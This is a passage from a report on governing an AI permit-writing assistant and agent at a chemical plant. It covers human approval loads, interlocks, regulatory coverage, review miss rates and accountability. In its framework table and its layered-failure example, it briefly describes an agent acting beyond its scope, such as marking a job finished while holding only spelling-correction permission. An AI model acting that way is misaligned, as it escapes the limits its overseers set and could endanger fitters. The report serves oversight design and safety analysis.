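Whichever of these choices the plant makes, it needs a way to work without the agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a mechanism that returns the work to conventional automation or to people, and want operators to add the AI's new ways of failing to their existing safety and incident procedures. NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure similarly calls for fail-safe operation. Advice published in July by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also mentions ways to interrupt or halt an agent. At the permit office, the control room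 should be able to suspend the agent without first finding the system administrator, and should then treat every closure still within its two-hour delay as open.

### The case against constant approval

Agents save labour because people don't have to attend to every step. If the agent takes ten steps to close a permit and each needs approval, closing 90 permits a day produces 900 requests. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take seven and a half hours, more than one person's working day at the plant. People would soon approve requests without reading them, and the plant would spend those hours for little human control.

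Asking for approval only at the final step is more realistic, but approving 90 closures a day at three minutes each would still take four and a half hours, in an office that is already short of review time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. But if a software fault wrongly marks a job as finished, every agent that reads the record may agree to close the permit.

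The objection is a good reason to require fewer approvals and spend longer on each. The plant could have a supervisor spend ten minutes at the pipe for each of the day's 18 jobs with acid or high pressure, and let the agent close the other 72 permits after the two-hour delay. The lock box would be in place for all 90. The supervisor's checks would take three hours a day instead of four and a half, and those 18 jobs would each get more than three times as much attention.

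The six agencies would probably not accept this arrangement, because they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, and a hot-water line can also scald a fitter. On their advice, the agent would close a permit by itself only when the job was cancelled before anyone touched the equipment. That saves much less labour, but it is the better starting point while the plant has no record of the agent's errors. Evidence that human approval is weak is a reason to install the interlock, but it does not justify letting the agent act alone on dangerous jobs.

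| Choice | What the permit agent may do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | List permits that look ready to close and records that conflict | New agents, and existing ones after a major update |
| Proposals that need approval | Prepare a closure for the supervisor at the job | Dangerous or unusual actions, if the approver can check something the agent has not seen |
| Reversible actions within limits | Close permits for cancelled jobs, at most five an hour | Frequent actions with low stakes, if people can undo an error before it matters |
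| Conventional interlock | Nothing that releases the valve keys | Beneath each of the other choices, wherever an error could injure somebody |

The agencies recommend giving an agent more independence gradually and reducing it after failures. As with tests of a safety function, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's proposed permit closures are wrong would take about 3,000 proposals without an error, and somebody would have to check each one at the pipe. At 90 proposals a day, that would take 34 working days. A new version of the model could behave differently, so the count would have to start again. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the plant will never finish the count, so the agent should not close permits for live jobs by itself.

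## Deciding whether the framework is enough and closing the gaps

The permit office now knows how many errors its reviewers miss, how little time they have, and how long an audit would take to reveal a worse model, but someone still has to decide whether to keep using the assistant. Where the plant's frameworks already require someone to deal with one of these problems, the plant can mostly rely on them. For the other problems, it has to write its own rule, limit what the assistant does, or stop using it.

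### What each framework covers

The table shows how far three groups of frameworks cover seven effects of AI. Safety management means the American chemical rule and Annex 19, and functional safety means IEC 61508 and TR 5469. "Explicit" means the text names the effect, "broad reading" means a general clause could cover it, and "absent" means no clause covers it.

| Effect of AI | AI governance frameworks | Safety management | Functional safety |
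|---|---|---|---|
| The tool repeats an unexamined assumption | Broad reading: AI Act, Article 26, relevant input data | Broad reading: management of change, which covers work practices | Absent: the tool rules apply only to building safety systems |
| An AI draft narrows the hazard analysis | Absent: the risk assessments concern the AI, not the analyses it writes | Broad reading: someone on the team must have experience of the process | Broad reading: confidence in off-line tools |
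| Reviewers accept wrong output | Explicit: AI Act, Article 14; NIST's 2024 companion document | Broad reading: hazard analysis must cover human factors | Broad reading: a person can be part of a safety-related system |
| Reviewers have too little time | Broad reading: Article 26, support for overseers | Broad reading: human factors again | Absent |
| Staff lose skill | Broad reading: Article 26 and ISO/IEC 42001, competence | Broad reading: refresher training as often as necessary | Absent: the competence rules concern people who work on safety systems |
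| The model changes or drifts | Explicit: ISO/IEC 42001, annex on sources of risk; NIST's manage function | Broad reading: management of change; Annex 19 on identifying changes | Explicit, but only as advice: TR 5469 on models that keep learning |
| An agent acts beyond its scope | Broad reading: Article 14, ability to override and stop | Broad reading: management of change for each new permission | Absent for the agent, although IEC 61508 covers an interlock that stops it |

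These entries are judgements about wording, and another reader might change one or two. But every entry under safety management depends on a broad reading of the chemical rule, which gives a plant a duty in each row. A plant that reads the rule narrowly may have none of these duties.

Even explicit coverage is weaker than it seems. Article 14 probably does not apply to a chemical plant's permit tool, and ISO/IEC 42001 mentions drift but lets the organisation decide how thoroughly to check for it. Narrowed hazard analysis is the least well covered. The most useful clause is about who should be on the team, and no framework specifies whether the team may read the AI's list of hazards before making its own.

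The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes governance for AI agents as only just beginning to emerge. It sets out ten principles, including giving an agent the fewest permissions it needs and being able to interrupt it. Some of these are well established, but managing several agents that work together is still a subject for research.

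### Adding up the faulty plans

The number of faulty plans that pass review each day at the permit office is

N × q × (1 − c) × m

Here N is the number of permits, q is the share of jobs with a wrong drawing (1 in 200), c is the share of those that the walk catches, and m is the share of the remaining errors that reviewers miss.

| Arrangement | Faulty plans passing review each day | In 250 working days | If the office works every day of the year |
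|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI: 60 permits, walk, 10% missed | 0.003 | 0.75 | 1 |
| With the AI: 90 permits, no walk, 40% missed | 0.18 | 45 | 66 |
| Review back to 10% missed, still no walk | 0.045 | 11 | 16 |
| Walk restored, 40% missed | 0.018 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Walk restored and 10% missed | 0.0045 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The office now lets through 60 times as many faulty plans as before. Losing the walk accounts for a factor of 10 and the weaker review for a factor of 4, so losing the walk still matters most. To match the improvement from restoring the walk through review alone, the reviewers would have to miss only 4% of faulty plans, which is better than they ever managed.

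These figures are counts of faulty plans, not injuries. A faulty plan may injure no one, for example if the pipe happens to be empty or a fitter notices pressure before loosening the last bolt, but it can also injure a whole crew.

The estimate for the restored walk is also the least certain. Writers who are out of practice might catch only 7 wrong drawings in 10, and then 13.5 faulty plans would pass review in 250 working days instead of 4.5. The formula also assumes that reviewers are as likely to catch an error the writer missed as any other. If a pipe is hidden behind insulation, both may miss it, and if reviewers missed every error that got past the walk, the 4.5 would rise to about 11. The walk might instead help reviewers, because its notes would be back in the file.

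Restoring the walk also weakens the case for buying the assistant. Suppose the six writers work seven hours a day and spend 42 minutes on each permit without the assistant and 28 with it. The assistant then raises the office's output from 60 permits a day to 90. If the walk takes ten minutes, restoring it brings the time per permit to 38 minutes and output to about 66 permits a day. So about 24 of the 30 extra permits came from skipping the walk rather than from faster drafting.

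### Relying on existing duties

Regulators and lawyers tend to think the law already covers a case like this. HSE starts from the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it, so the plant could not pass the problem to its supplier. According to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), HSE set out its position in January 2026 and does not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

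An article for manufacturers in National Law Review takes a similar view of American law. OSHA has issued no rules specific to AI in safety programmes, so its ordinary standards apply. So does the general duty clause, Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to protect staff from recognised serious hazards. An employer cannot hand these duties to a vendor or an algorithm. The article applies the same reasoning to lockout/tagout, the American standard for isolating equipment before anyone works on it. Employers may use AI to detect missing locks, but people must carry out the isolation procedures, training and periodic inspections. At the permit office, an inspector who traced a plan along the real pipework would in effect repeat the walk that was lost, though only for a few jobs.

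The best argument for this view is that the duties already apply. A plant operator does not have to wait for the next edition of IEC 61508, NIST's profile for critical infrastructure or the postponed articles of the AI Act. The operator also cannot avoid the duties by calling the assistant office software, because they depend on the danger to staff.

Regulators can also apply old rules to new tools. In April 2026, without needing an AI law, FDA sent a warning letter (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026) to a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. According to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records, apparently without reviewing them, and has since stopped making drugs. The letter told the company that "you must review the AI generated documents", as quoted in NutraIngredients'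 *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) points out that FDA does not prohibit AI in this work, but the manufacturer remains responsible for complying. EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* applies the lesson to documents such as lockout procedures, where a mistake can hurt someone sooner.

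The FDA case was easy, though, because it seems nobody had reviewed the documents. Every permit at the chemical plant has a reviewer's signature, so an inspector looking for missing reviews would find nothing wrong. The view that existing duties are enough relies on the middle column of the coverage table, where every entry depends on reading a duty broadly. The law requires the plant to control the risk of a wrong permit, but it does not require anyone to ask what the walk was for.

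Regulators can narrow this gap with a sentence or two of guidance. Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reported in July 2026 that Safe Work Australia, the national workplace safety policy body, says introducing or changing AI at work may introduce or change safety risks. A similar line in guidance on the chemical rule would make it much harder to install an AI assistant without an assessment. In Britain, HSE plans to consult on changing the regulations for reporting injuries and dangerous occurrences, which would be a good opportunity to ask employers whether an AI tool had prepared the work.

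### Extending existing methods

Ringstad and colleagues at Equinor propose adding AI to bow-tie diagrams, which oil companies already use. Each diagram has the accident in the middle, the safeguards that prevent it on the left, and those that limit the harm on the right. Engineers draw a separate diagram for each installation, so the result depends on local conditions rather than on a laboratory test of the model.

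In Ringstad and colleagues' framework, engineers ask how the AI affects each safeguard and consider three groups of pitfalls. Technical pitfalls include drift and training data with plenty of normal operation but few incidents. Pitfalls in how people work with the AI include relying on it too much and losing the ability to step in because they no longer do the core task. Organisational pitfalls include unclear roles, fading skills and too few resources to maintain the model.

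At the permit office, "fitters open a live line" would go in the middle of the diagram. The walk, the review and the locked valves would go on the left, and protective clothing and an emergency shower on the right. Anyone who included the walk would see that the assistant removes it. But an engineer working from the written procedure would leave the walk out, so a permit writer needs to help draw the diagram.

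*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes applying traditional risk assessment to autonomous systems in British industry. Chambers works in HSE's science division, but his proposal is not necessarily HSE policy.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) focuses more on failures that also weaken people's ability to notice them. It sorts these failures into five layers, which fit the permit office well.

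| Layer | What can go wrong | Example at the permit office |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | People cannot tell how well the evidence supports an answer | A plan that cites a drawing looks well supported even if the drawing is wrong |
| Control | Limits on instructions and permissions do not hold | An agent with permission to correct spelling marks a job as finished |
| Temporal | Safety does not last through updates, stored memory and long use | A new model version makes the old test results unreliable |
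| Organisational | People can no longer check, object to or stop the system | A reviewer has under ten minutes and no view of the pipe |
| Ecosystem | AI output spoils the information that people later rely on | AI-drafted permits fill the archive that reviewers consult |

The last row would be easy to overlook. Old permits can help reviewers spot a wrong drawing, but each new permit based on that drawing adds the same mistake to the archive. After a few years, the old permits that reviewers check may contain the mistake too, and their miss rate will rise even if they work as carefully as before. The office could slow this down by marking each archived permit to show whether anyone had walked the line.

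Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for a review in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. They recommend minimum review times, access to the original evidence, a named person responsible for the system's safety throughout, and agreed thresholds for stopping it. They also recommend measuring how long reviews take and how often reviewers catch errors planted to test them. They think safety reviews should assess whether an AI system makes an organisation better or worse at correcting errors. If anyone at the plant had assessed the assistant this way, they would probably have discovered what the walk revealed.

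Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, and it does not specify how many minutes a review needs or how many missed errors should stop a system. Even so, these extensions would turn most of the broad readings in the coverage table into explicit duties. Narrowed hazard analysis is the main exception, because neither the bow-tie nor the five layers settles whether people should search for hazards before they see the AI's answer.

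### Requiring authorisation before use

Some people want a formal decision before an organisation may use an AI system. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Daniel Djan Saparning compares AI with aircraft, which need an airworthiness certificate, and medicines, which need approval. He argues that hospitals can start using an AI system on little more than the vendor's assurances.

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, the decision applies to a particular use and not to a model in general. An application would describe the model, its data, the actions it can take, the human oversight, the technical controls and the intended use. The use then gets a score from 0 to 100 for each of risk (R), alignment with human goals and professional norms (A), effects on third parties (E), control (C) and auditability (T). It passes if

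min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold for that country and field. Because the lowest score decides, good records cannot make up for poor control. In safety-critical work, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must pass as well. The outcome is approval, approval with conditions or denial. An approval has an expiry date, and the authority can revoke it after a serious incident, drift or a change in the rules.

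The requirement on confidence intervals is demanding. Suppose the permit plant required its reviewers to catch at least 80% of wrong drawings. A review that caught 45 of 50 seeded errors would score 90%, but it would fail because its true rate could be as low as about 79%. A review that caught 90 of 100 would have the same score and pass. The rule gives an organisation a reason to collect more evidence and prevents it from relying on a small test that happened to go well.

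The scheme has weaknesses. R is defined as the probability and severity of harm, yet a use needs a high R to pass, so the scale has to be reversed for the rule to make sense. Someone also has to choose the thresholds. And a certificate is unreliable if the description it is based on is wrong or incomplete. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX based on assumptions about pilots that proved false. If the permit office's application listed only a writer, a reviewer and a signature, an authority could approve it without knowing about the walk.

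Authorisation would require someone to take responsibility for every row of the coverage table before the tool goes into use, and again when the approval expires. It would not fill any gap by itself. No regulator issues authorisation certificates for permit assistants, but a plant manager could issue an internal one. An organisation could combine all three views if the manager based the certificate on a bow-tie and required the measurements that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend.

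### Four decisions open to the plant

| Decision | When it is suitable | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Add clauses to the safety management system | The plant knows which safeguards the AI affects and can measure them | The manager who approves other changes to the process |
| Write a safety case for the workflow | An error could kill, and safety depends on how the AI and several people work together | The plant manager, after an independent person has challenged the argument |
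| Restrict the use | The evidence is good enough for some jobs but not for others | The maintenance manager, with the safety manager's agreement |
| Decline the use | Nobody can replace or measure a lost safeguard, or replacing it costs more than the AI saves | The plant manager |

Adding clauses is the cheapest of these, and most plants should start there. The permit office's clauses might say:

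- A new AI tool, model version, prompt, type of reference document, user group or agent permission counts as a change. Nobody may call it a replacement in kind unless it has passed the plant's own tests.
- Before approving a change, the assessor watches the work and asks staff what each step last caught.
- Each permit records what the writer and reviewer checked the plan against. A drawing does not count as evidence that the same drawing is right.
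- A team finishes its own hazard list before it opens one written by AI.
- The office tests its reviewers with seeded errors twice a year and reports the miss rate to the plant manager.

The fourth clause covers what the frameworks and their proposed extensions all leave out. It costs no money to write, but managers have to protect the time for it.

A safety case suits the 18 daily jobs that involve acid or high pressure. The plant might claim that no more than one faulty plan a year passes review on these jobs. With the walk restored and a 40% miss rate, the estimate is 0.9 a year. But the seeded-error test left a range of about 28% to 54% for the miss rate, so the true figure could be from about 0.6 to 1.2 a year. An independent reviewer should therefore reject the claim as it stands. The plant could run a larger test, but it would be better to require fitters to prove that the line is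 empty before they loosen the bolts, because that protects them even when the plan is wrong.

The plant could restrict the use by having its writers draft those 18 jobs by hand, with a walk, and letting the assistant draft the rest. Even if the review did not improve, faulty plans for dangerous jobs that pass it would fall from 9 a year to 0.9. The writers would need 756 of their 2,520 minutes for the dangerous jobs and could draft 63 others in the time left, for a total of 81 permits a day. Reviewing 81 permits would still fill 96% of the reviewers' time, so the plant would also need a third reviewer or a lower limit. The restriction could fail if the office uses its drawings to decide which jobs are dangerous, because a wrong drawing can put an acid line on the safe list.

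Declining the assistant is a reasonable choice here because walking every job again reduces the time it saves. If the assistant allows only 6 extra permits a day with a walk for every job, the plant has to weigh that gain against the subscription, the seeded-error tests, the audits and the practice drills. A plant where the walk takes 15 minutes would save no time. That plant might do better to use AI to find conflicts between drawings and recent photographs, since correcting the drawings would help everyone who uses them.

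### Who signs for the decision

Many workplaces have no formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, an American company that sells lockout/tagout devices, polled 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Only 18% said their workplace had such a policy, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026).

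TRADESAFE also ran a small experiment, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026). Respondents read about a safety procedure with a mistake in it, which was described at random as written by a person, drafted by AI and reviewed by a person, or drafted by AI without review.

| How the procedure came about | Respondents who blamed company leadership or the safety department |
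|---|---|
| AI draft, no review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
| AI draft, reviewed | 39% |

When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, only 9% blamed the employee who had handled it. If the three groups were roughly equal, with about 170 people each, chance could easily explain the difference between 56% and 49%, but is much less likely to explain the difference between 56% and 39%. The survey therefore suggests that people blame leaders less when somebody has reviewed an AI draft, but it doesn't suggest that they judge AI more harshly than a human writer.

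This gives managers a bad incentive, because a reviewer's signature may protect them from blame whether or not the reviewer can catch anything. In the survey, 74% of company leaders said that independent review takes place, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. TRADESAFE's vice president suggests that leaders may know about checks that others never see, but safety professionals would often be the ones doing the checking.

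The sponsor has an interest in the subject, and the published account does not explain how respondents were recruited. The sample is probably good enough to show that many workplaces lack a policy, but not to estimate how often AI-generated documents cause harm. One in five respondents reported seeing an adverse outcome linked to an error in such a document, but several may have described the same event. Colleagues' confidence should also give a manager little reassurance. In a survey that the National Safety Council ran with a software vendor, more than 80% of respondents thought their organisation was mostly or fully ready for AI, according to Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*.

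At the permit office, a reviewer should sign only for what they checked, for example that the plan agrees with the drawing and the notes from the walk. The plant manager should sign for the whole arrangement, because only the manager can hire another reviewer, slow the office down or switch the assistant off. The supplier can promise to announce new versions, but it cannot accept the risk on behalf of the fitters' employer. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and the open-source community, and that none of these can ensure safety alone.

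The manager should also sign a statement that gives the number of faulty plans expected to pass review, such as "I accept that about 4.5 faulty plans a year will pass review, and I rely on the fitters' check to stop them." This is uncomfortable to sign, and a manager who refuses has good reason to choose one of the other options.

### What should reopen the decision

The plant manager should agree in advance which evidence would make the plant reconsider, and what happens while somebody investigates.

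| Evidence | What the office does in the meantime |
|---|---|
| A fitter finds pressure in a line that the permit listed as isolated | Suspends open permits in that area and walks each job again |
| Two such reports in one month | Stops using the assistant |
| Reviewers miss 27 or more of 50 seeded errors | Issues no more than 60 permits a day |
| The supplier announces a new model version | Stays on the old version or drafts by hand until the tests are complete |
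| Somebody requests a new permission for an agent | Withholds it until management of change is complete |
| Twelve months have passed since the last signature | Stops using the assistant unless the manager signs again |

The thresholds are based on the figures the manager accepted. At 4.5 faulty plans a year, two or more would be found in the same month only about once in 18 months, even if every faulty plan were found. If the reviewers' true miss rate is still 40%, they would miss 27 or more of 50 seeded errors only about 3% of the time. A plant with more dangerous work might choose lower thresholds and accept more false alarms.

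Somebody at the plant should also be assigned to track changes in outside rules and guidance, because regulators will not notify each permit office. Where the coverage table relies on a broad reading of a framework, HSE's planned guidance or NIST's profile could create an explicit duty. The AI Act's high-risk rules are due to apply to listed uses from December 2027.

New evidence can also justify relaxing a rule. If the plant surveyed its pipework and reduced the share of wrong drawings from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, about 4.5 faulty plans a year would pass review without any walks, the same number as with a walk for every job at today's error rate. The manager could then reasonably limit walks to dangerous jobs and a random sample of the others, which would show whether the drawings were going out of date again.
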